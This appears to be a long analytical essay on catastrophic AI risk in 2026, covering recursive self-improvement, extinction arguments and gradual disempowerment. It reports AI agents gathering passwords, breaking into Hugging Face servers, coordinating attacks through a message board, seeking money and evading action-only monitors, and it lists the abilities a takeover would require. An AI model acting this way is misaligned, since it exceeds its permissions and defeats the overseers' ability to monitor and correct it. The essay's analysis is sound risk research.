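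Some of this looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the models sought things that nobody had trained them to value for their own sake. Several of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. In one of Anthropic's runs, a Claude model tried and failed to get money it needed for an intermediate step in its exercise.

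The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI models seek control. All of these models had been instructed to break into computer systems, though not the ones involved in these incidents, and they ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. When OpenAI repeated its tests with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". In most of its runs, the model believed it was in a simulation because Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it recognised that the target was real. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and some deliberately disrupted the others' theft of private data.

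Companies and outside experts disagree about how worried to be. Anthropic attributes its own incidents mainly to faulty test setups. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, a question it had raised earlier in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that, when testers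 told models to escape a weak simulated sandbox, recent models evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did.

### What taking control would require

Escaping a test environment falls far short of taking control of a country or the world. To stay outside human control permanently, a system would need several abilities at once. The table compares these abilities with the closest events that developers or the institute have reported.

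| What an AI would have to do | Nearest event in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hide its aims from its overseers | The AI Security Institute found that models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked | Doing this unprompted, for months |
| Work on computers its developer does not control | OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, as Axios reports | Staying there after people found out |
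| Get money, equipment and human helpers | A Claude model tried to get money and failed | Success, on a scale that mattered |
| Withstand an organised response | None; OpenAI began stopping the test runs once an alarm went off | Copies elsewhere, or some means of deterring people |
| Keep power stations and chip factories running without people | None | Robots and machines able to do most physical work |

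The third ability might be easier to get than it sounds, since an AI can do paid work, commit fraud or persuade people to help it without their knowing it is an AI. An AI could also take control without the last ability by leaving people to run the power stations. It would need that ability to cause extinction, however, unless it was willing to be destroyed as well.

Human oversight was flawed in July, but not hopeless. OpenAI's agents first used their improvised message board on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the company did not grasp its extent until July. OpenAI later found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging as long as models keep reasoning in words people can read, but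 the AI Security Institute's findings suggest developers can't count on that for ever.

### Whether other AI systems could hold it back

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others, and offers North Korea as an example. With its more than 50 nuclear bombs, it would probably have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries have powerful weapons too.

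Barak applies this to AI by measuring intelligence, very roughly, in computing power. Attackers and defenders each use some of it, and most goes to ordinary business. Greater intelligence helps both sides, so he expects defenders to keep their advantage as long as they have much more computing power. For example, if there is a cheaper way to make some terrible weapon, well-behaved AI systems would probably discover it first and give people time to prepare. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its death toll, so that killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

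Barak concedes that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. His argument therefore depends on several superintelligences existing at about the same time, and on most of them being aligned. The first condition fails if one system improves itself so quickly that no other can catch up. The second is doubtful if current training methods share a flaw, because the defending systems might have it too. Even hundreds of copies of one model can fail together, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Agents with different tasks took up one another's goals, and one that had held back from an attack went ahead when another posted "GO". Some agents refused or interfered, which supports Barak's argument, but they did not stop the break-in.

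Still, Barak's argument is a serious objection to the idea that the first misaligned superintelligence must be fatal. It is a stronger argument against extinction than against disempowerment, because people whose survival depends on one group of superintelligences holding off another might live safely without being in charge of anything. Containing North Korea has not led it to give up its weapons, and even a successful balance of power could similarly leave people living beside a hostile AI they cannot remove.

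### From lost control to extinction

People who fear extinction argue first that an AI in control might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Most of them do not suppose that it would hate us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that was supposed to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and turned the whole planet, including its inhabitants, into computers to do so. An AI trying to get as much energy and material as possible might also cover farmland with factories or heat the planet beyond what people can bear. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting them dead, usually by taking over the land they lived on.

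The second reason is that people could be rivals. Even if they could not defeat a superintelligence, they might build another one with different goals, having already built the first. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would give the AI a reason to remove people early on. But an AI that controlled the chip factories and the electricity supply might not need to kill everyone to stop them from building another. Much depends on whether it still needed people to work for it and whether it cared about them at all. If it valued people even slightly, it might leave them a small part of the world's resources, enough to keep them alive but not to put them back in charge.

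The broad routes people discuss are disease, war and the failure of the systems that supply food, water and electricity. An AI might cause such disasters directly, by attacking computers or controlling machines, or it might persuade or pay people to cause them. The same disasters could also happen without a misaligned AI, if people used an obedient one to harm others.

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes how he and other researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined how hard it would be to kill everyone. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change, and found that extinction would be hard to cause because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer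 does not rule extinction out, but he thinks an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, win people's help while hiding its purpose, and survive without people to maintain it.

The first of these requirements is too strict, because an AI could cause human extinction without having it as an objective. People wiped out the dodo without setting out to, and Minsky's machine would do the same to us. However, causing extinction as a side effect makes the other requirements harder to meet, since an AI would need an enormous industry of its own before it could make the planet uninhabitable. Building one would take time, and people would probably notice.

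RAND's analysis is most convincing about a single sudden attack. It is less informative about an AI that has already taken control and could follow one disaster with another or search for survivors over many years. Advocates of a halt add that a superintelligence could find methods that no human analyst has thought of. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and the same argument could be used to dismiss any estimate of how hard extinction would be. On the evidence available, killing every human looks much harder than defeating human institutions.

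Disempowering humanity would require far less than causing its extinction. An AI would only have to keep the survivors from ever rebuilding a society that could challenge it, and could do so without reaching every island and mountain village. If 800,000 people lived on in a world that machines permanently controlled, that would still be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity had not gone extinct.

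## Whether AI that improves AI leaves time to correct mistakes

Advocates of a halt argue that humanity would get only one try at building a superintelligence. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer by learning from explosions and crashes, but an AI that had permanently escaped human control would stop anyone from building a corrected version.

Developers can practise on weaker systems, and OpenAI learned a lot from the Hugging Face attack. But a safeguard that works on a system too weak to take control may fail on one strong enough to do so. How serious this problem is depends largely on speed. If each generation of AI arrives a year after the last and is only slightly more capable, most faults should appear in systems that people can still switch off. If several generations go by in a few weeks, developers may still be studying one model's faults when a far more capable model is already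 at work. In 2026 OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its agents were doing on their improvised message board.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The usual reason to expect such speed is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

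For half a century, AI that improves AI was speculation. Companies are now pursuing it, including a start-up named Recursive, as the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that can do all AI research from AI progress that keeps accelerating without more people or computing power. Progress could slow down even after AI took over all the research, if each improvement was harder to find than the last.

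### A simple growth model

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI. Its efficiency doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI doing that research now works twice as fast. So each doubling takes

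2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 511 years |

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 20 months, at which point efficiency would, mathematically, become infinite. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress soon almost stops. Progress by the same AI researchers could therefore speed up or slow down, depending on whether r is above or below 1.

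The r = 2 case also shows why people worry about having time to correct mistakes. After the seventh doubling, all the remaining doublings together take less than two months, which is less time than OpenAI took to understand its own agents.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must leave out some limits, most importantly computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a training run that takes a month on the available chips still takes a month even if the researcher thinks a thousand times faster. Extra researchers also get in one another's way, and software can improve only so far, since no program could make a pocket calculator as intelligent as a person.

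In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include these limits. They keep computing power fixed and make r fall as software approaches its ceiling. They also multiply the exponent by a number p, so each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their middle assumptions imply a p of about 0.3. If r stays at 2, each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings lasts about five years instead of 20 months, without counting the further slowdown from the ceiling.

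Their best guess for r is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this figure to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because the figure leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training. Then they lower it, mainly because an explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips and because ideas would get harder to find. Progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1, but these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the data hardly settle which would happen. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to this kind of weakness in the data and models.

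Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent, though they warn that their exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which no AI can do yet.

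### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and limits on computing power came up in 11. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

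Some company researchers thought academics were sceptical because they had not seen how fast AI was advancing, and sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. If that happens, outsiders might be late to learn that progress has accelerated.

The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. The team invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had already published on recursive self-improvement or came through its own contacts. Krueger also campaigns for a moratorium. Still, 15 of the participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Researchers have since begun to measure this difference.

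### Measurements from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to speeding up its own development without outside help. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. That is below the threshold, but they found signs that it was rising.

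Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true, because if improvements keep getting harder to find, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace.

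OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, calculates that OpenAI's logarithmic measure of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

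The fall may have a more ordinary cause than a feedback loop. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that when it succeeded, two years of human research and a backlog of computing power took effect almost at once. If so, the fall should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a feedback loop would keep it going. The 2026 figures don't yet show which explanation is right.

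Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress in capabilities sped up on three of four measures, at about the time companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. But human researchers could have caused that speedup by changing their methods, without any help from AI.

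The best direct evidence on research ideas comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing which texts to train a small model on. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI programmer wrote everyone's code. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

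Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt 2.3 times as efficiently (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), using about ten hours of computing where the expert needed 23. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the result carries over to real laboratories, AI could get more out of each experiment and so ease the bottleneck that the simple model leaves out.

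Other results from the same test are less striking. The quality of the models' final solutions, measured without accounting for computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Researchers often work without a known scoring rule, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance.

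None of the 540 official submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. This is consistent with the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI's recent proofs, though impressive, do not show that it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. But the human experts in TasteVal didn't invent anything either. The problems were probably too small to require it, so the result is weak evidence about whether people are better at inventing than AI.

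Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figures into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers, the acceleration of progress would sustain itself under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would happen only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. A company can therefore automate most of its research with little acceleration, then accelerate greatly when it automates the rest, so the present lack of a speed-up is less reassuring than it looks.

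### What the process might produce

Even someone who knew the value of r would not know what the resulting AI would do. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not use space probes to take over most of the universe. He concluded that the members had quite different futures in mind.

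He describes three possible outcomes, apart from the process stalling. The result might be a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks and proves theorems with ease but stays mostly in the digital world. It might run factories and robots by itself, for reasons people could still follow. Or it might think in terms that people cannot grasp at all. Asking us for feedback would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, because the dog's preferences about dinner and the park don't help much with that question.

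Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show that one of these futures is more likely than the others, and he doubts that many people have tried. Better computer security would be a sensible precaution in the first future but nearly useless in the third. He concludes that nobody can currently call the process safe. The same ignorance is also a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that it would end in disaster.

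Many people at AI companies hope that AI will also do safety research, so that safety keeps up with AI progress. Conitzer thinks some such help is worthwhile but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". If people start the process and then take no further part, their last alignment work is creating the first system, which is either aligned or not. This is a more precise form of the argument that we have only one try, and it applies only if people really do stop taking part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But oversight takes time, and a company that insists on it may fall behind one that does not.

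### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, who also criticised the argument that AI would seek power, thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on weak assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually stops. For example, under a well-known 1960 model that extended past trends, the world's population would have become infinite in 2026.

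Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by using vastly more money and labour. He is right about this, but it does not rule out an explosion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort doubled only about four times, which would make r roughly 5. If the chips had been able to do the research, with nothing else in short supply, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly found that standard economic models often predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Thorstad's argument requires ideas to become harder to find so quickly that r falls below 1, and his examples do not show that.

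Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds improve exponentially. Similarly, in TasteVal, research efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch index. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks what "intelligence" means in such claims. If it grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which hardly anyone believes.

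His strongest objection is about bottlenecks, including physical ones such as energy and the cost of chip factories. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this objection. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up while people were still involved in most code changes, and the gains that Jaffe and Sherburn projected largely disappeared once enough of the budget went to human researchers and experiments.

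But a tenfold speed-up would still turn a year of progress into about five weeks. Thorstad concedes that harder ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The argument that there is only one try may not need a larger advance than that. It requires AI to move from a level people can control to one they can't before people find and correct its faults, and nobody knows how far apart those levels are.

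## How people could lose power gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI had goals that conflict with ours or the means to defeat anyone who tried to stop it, both of which it would need to seize control. In its account, people lose influence because companies and governments need them less and less, even if the owners of AI systems ask only for ordinary things, such as lower costs or quicker decisions. David Krueger, who campaigns for a moratorium, is one of the paper's six authors.

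According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A factory needs workers who are healthy, trained and willing to turn up, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that economies and states serve people mostly because people are "extremely useful" to them, so we should expect them to serve people less once human thinking stops being useful. Their dependence on people is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it.

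### The economy

People currently do most of the economy's work, and in most rich countries wages make up more than half of national income. Workers spend their wages, so companies do well by making things people want. They can also quit or strike, which gives employers a reason to treat them tolerably.

If AI becomes better and cheaper at most of this work, an insurer that keeps a thousand claims handlers would have to charge more than a rival that has replaced them. It would lose customers even if its managers wanted to keep their staff. Competition would also push managers to hand over their own decisions, because a company that waits for its board to meet would fall behind one whose AI decides in seconds. People might keep the formal authority to approve decisions but lack the time or knowledge to examine them.

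As wages shrink, people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces and AI-run companies buy a larger one, so the economy produces more of what those companies use, such as chips, warehouses and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. In the milder one, people might live better than today while their share of the world's wealth and their say in its future shrink. In the more severe one, they might be unable to afford necessities because AI-run companies could pay more for the same land, water and energy. For example, a landowner who earns €1,000 a year from a wheat field would probably stop growing wheat if a data centre operator offered €50,000 a year for the land.

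People have feared for two centuries that machines would cause mass unemployment, but new jobs have so far replaced the old ones. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers might have to change occupation.

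Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, so people could move to work that machines could not do. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would compete for the new jobs too. People might still find work, but at very low pay. If an AI can do an hour's bookkeeping for ten cents, few employers will pay a person much more. Some jobs, such as those of priests and footballers, would survive because customers want a human being, but they seem unlikely to support most of the population. Past automation is therefore reassuring only as long as people remain better or cheaper than machines at a lot of valuable work.

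### The state

Governments need their citizens' money and labour, which gives citizens some power even between elections. A hypothetical example of a government shows how they could lose that power.

Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, of which €80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If it spends €4 billion on schools and health care, people earn more and pay an extra €6 billion in tax, so even a selfish finance minister would approve. Then AI-run companies take over most production. Total revenue doubles, but taxes on people's wages and spending now raise only €10 billion. If the return on schools and health care falls in the same proportion, the €4 billion yields only €0.75 billion in extra tax.

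| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly revenue | €100 billion | €200 billion |
| From people's wages and spending | €80 billion | €10 billion |
| From companies | €20 billion | €190 billion |
| Extra revenue from €4 billion spent on schools and health care | €6 billion | €0.75 billion |
| Share of yearly revenue at stake if people earn and spend nothing for a month | 6.7% | 0.4% |

The government can now easily afford better schools, but it no longer profits from them, and power stations for data centres might be a much better investment. Voters still have some influence because they can demand schools, but the influence that came from the government needing them has passed to the companies that now supply 95 percent of the revenue.

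The nearest real cases are rentier states, which rely largely on income from natural resources. The Gulf monarchies pay many of their citizens generously out of oil and gas money and give them little say in government. Norway also has oil but is a healthy democracy. It was one before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work. These cases suggest that a government with its own source of money can ignore its citizens more easily, but won't necessarily do so.

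Governments also need people to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Officials can also leak documents, resign or delay their work. A ruler with obedient AI systems for police work, administration and war would no longer have to worry about such resistance. The better those systems were at following orders, the weaker this check on power would be.

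### Why a repair in one place may fail in another

The state could make up for falling wages by taxing AI companies and giving people the money, but citizens would have less power to demand this once their wages had fallen. By then the companies would have more money for lobbying, and the state would depend on them for revenue. Citizens would have less money to organise with and could no longer threaten a damaging strike. AI might also shape much of what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to agree on what to do.

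Suppose a parliament considers a law that a person must review every loan an AI refuses. The banks object to the cost. The finance ministry consults its own AI, which correctly predicts that some banks would move abroad. The parliament weakens the law until a clerk only has to click "approve" several hundred times a day. Nobody has lied or disobeyed, but the next attempt to require human review will be harder because even more of the economy will depend on automatic decisions.

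People who lose economic power also lose some of the political power they would need to win it back, and vice versa. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as taxes on AI profits and rules that keep people involved in important decisions, but they regard these as "stopgaps". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) suggests that this disaster may be the hardest to stop, partly because no single event, such as a break-in or an attack, would make it clear that it was time to act.

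Kulveit and his co-authors call the result existential because it could be worldwide and permanent. A country that kept people in charge might lose out to countries that did not. Once people everywhere had lost their money, votes and practical importance, nobody could reverse the change. People also need a lot of land and energy to live, so an economy that no longer depended on them might eventually leave them without enough to survive.

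*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, January 2026) describes a quick route to extinction through "rogue AI" as well as this gradual one. Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless governments change course, and he thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not". That estimate covers both routes, so we cannot infer from it how likely he considers the gradual one. He thinks nothing short of an international ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

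*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. This is a real weakness, because chip factories and data centres need stable governments, investors and paying customers, and a society in which most people were losing their income might have none of these. An economic collapse would be terrible, but it could stop the process while people could still run things themselves. It would help little, though, if it came only after AI-run companies had learned to supply one another.

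### What the data show so far

The best-known recent figures on AI and work come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. It found that the United States has about 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent, fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

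Employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. If this lasts, fewer young people will get the experience that senior jobs require, and companies may later have fewer people able to check what the AI does.

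The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. It found no detectable effect on employment in the most exposed occupations, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. The lowest-paid workers were hit hardest, and top earners showed no significant effect. This fits poorly with the view that AI mainly harms office professionals, although falling pay would also reduce workers' bargaining power.

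None of this is strong evidence for the full claim. Losing office jobs takes little power from people who find equally good work elsewhere, and even mass unemployment would not disempower people whose government still listened to them. Better evidence would be a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to workers, followed by governments paying less attention to voters. Even that could have causes other than AI. The lack of such evidence in 2026 is not very reassuring, because the argument concerns AI that can replace people in nearly everything, which present systems can't do.

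Researchers have also looked for a similar loss of control in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and McCain, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time. Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its AI on user ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

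*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) puts the central feedback loop into a mathematical model. The AI in the model only gives advice, but its earlier advice can increase its later influence. This might go unnoticed because the change each month can be small. For example, if someone leaves a fifth of their decisions to an AI, and each month hands over a tenth of those they still make themselves, they will make only about 23 percent of their own decisions after a year. A model like this can show that the loop is possible, but not how fast it works in practice or whether most people would stop handing over decisions.

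### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the fullest criticism. It accepts that human wages may disappear but denies that all people would lose power as a result. It argues that someone must own the AI systems and receive the profits, and by default that will be people. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep making more of them until competition drove those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

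The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a small group of people. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone will be disempowered, but under this prediction most of the world's population, who own very little, would still lose power. Whether rule by a few hundred owners and officials would be an existential catastrophe depends on how they treated everyone else and whether anyone could ever replace them.

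In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors answered a similar objection. He said he has very little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and he thinks many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. Owners who can't follow what their AI systems do might own them only on paper. He also expects AI systems to gain legal rights, and if they could own property, some of the profits might no longer belong to people. His critic replied that shareholders already know little but still get most of the surplus. That seems right as long as courts enforce shareholders' claims and somebody can tell when a company is cheating them.

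Duvenaud, another co-author, compares today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but industry created an enormous new source of wealth that mostly went to others. The comparison shows that existing owners can lose their position without a political revolution. It is weaker support for the idea that humanity as a whole would end up with nothing, because the new wealth went to other people and many aristocrats lived comfortably through their decline.

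The essay also argues that competition is unlikely to force leaders to give up control. Governments can regulate companies, only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would have strong reasons to avoid losing power. It adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from better AI than they have now. Kulveit's side can point out that AI companies already race while their leaders warn about the danger, and that people might not understand the problem well until they have little power left to solve it.

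### Why aligned AI might not prevent it

An aligned AI at a bank helps the bank, and one at a ministry helps the minister. Neither has the job of keeping ordinary people influential, and if their owners compete, each may help its owner do things that leave everyone worse off.

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to keep slow human oversight of their armed forces. If both keep it, each gains 3 points a year. If only one drops it, that country gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each gains 1. Considering only a single year, an honest adviser would tell each government that it would gain more by dropping oversight, whatever the other did. Both would follow this advice, and each would get 1 point instead of 3.

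*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that leaders would face such choices repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible. Let δ be how much a government values next year compared with this one, and suppose one breach ends the deal for good. Keeping the deal is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if δ is at least 1/2, so two governments that value the future this much can cooperate if each can detect cheating. But the deal may fail if one year's advantage could be decisive, because the loser might never get a chance to retaliate. Truthful AI could help governments negotiate and detect cheating, but it could not change who gained from cheating.

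People might also reject good advice. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI built to satisfy people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack. For example, a minister may want to win the next election and also want the country to be safe in thirty years. An obedient AI may help mainly with the election, because the minister asks about it every day. Developers could build an AI that pushed people towards their long-term interests, but steering people in this way would conflict with the aim of keeping them in control.

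Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that AI systems together produce the future humanity would choose after careful thought, solving alignment would remove the risk almost by definition. But a company can make its AI obey its customers without getting close to that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even if humanity survives the other dangers, and knows of no good solution. Others in the LessWrong discussion doubt that it could happen if developers could align each AI with its user at little extra cost.

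*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all people is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Like several people on LessWrong, it criticizes the paper it responds to for never showing concretely how the heads of the leading governments and companies would lose their power. The essay then tries to supply such a story and calls the result more convincing than expected. In this story, about 20 leading AI companies compete, none of their systems seeks power, and customers increasingly choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. People come to think it fine for AI systems to spend resources on goals that no human values, and those who object control less of the economy each year. The story can happen without a revolt, but it requires slightly misaligned AI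 and a large change in what people believe and value.

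## What advanced AI may do to human culture

Culture is the ideas, habits, stories and norms that people pass on to one another, from table manners to religions. In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a third system, alongside the economy and the state, that people could gradually lose control of. Culture affects the other two, because citizens who come to believe that machines should run things won't vote to stop them.

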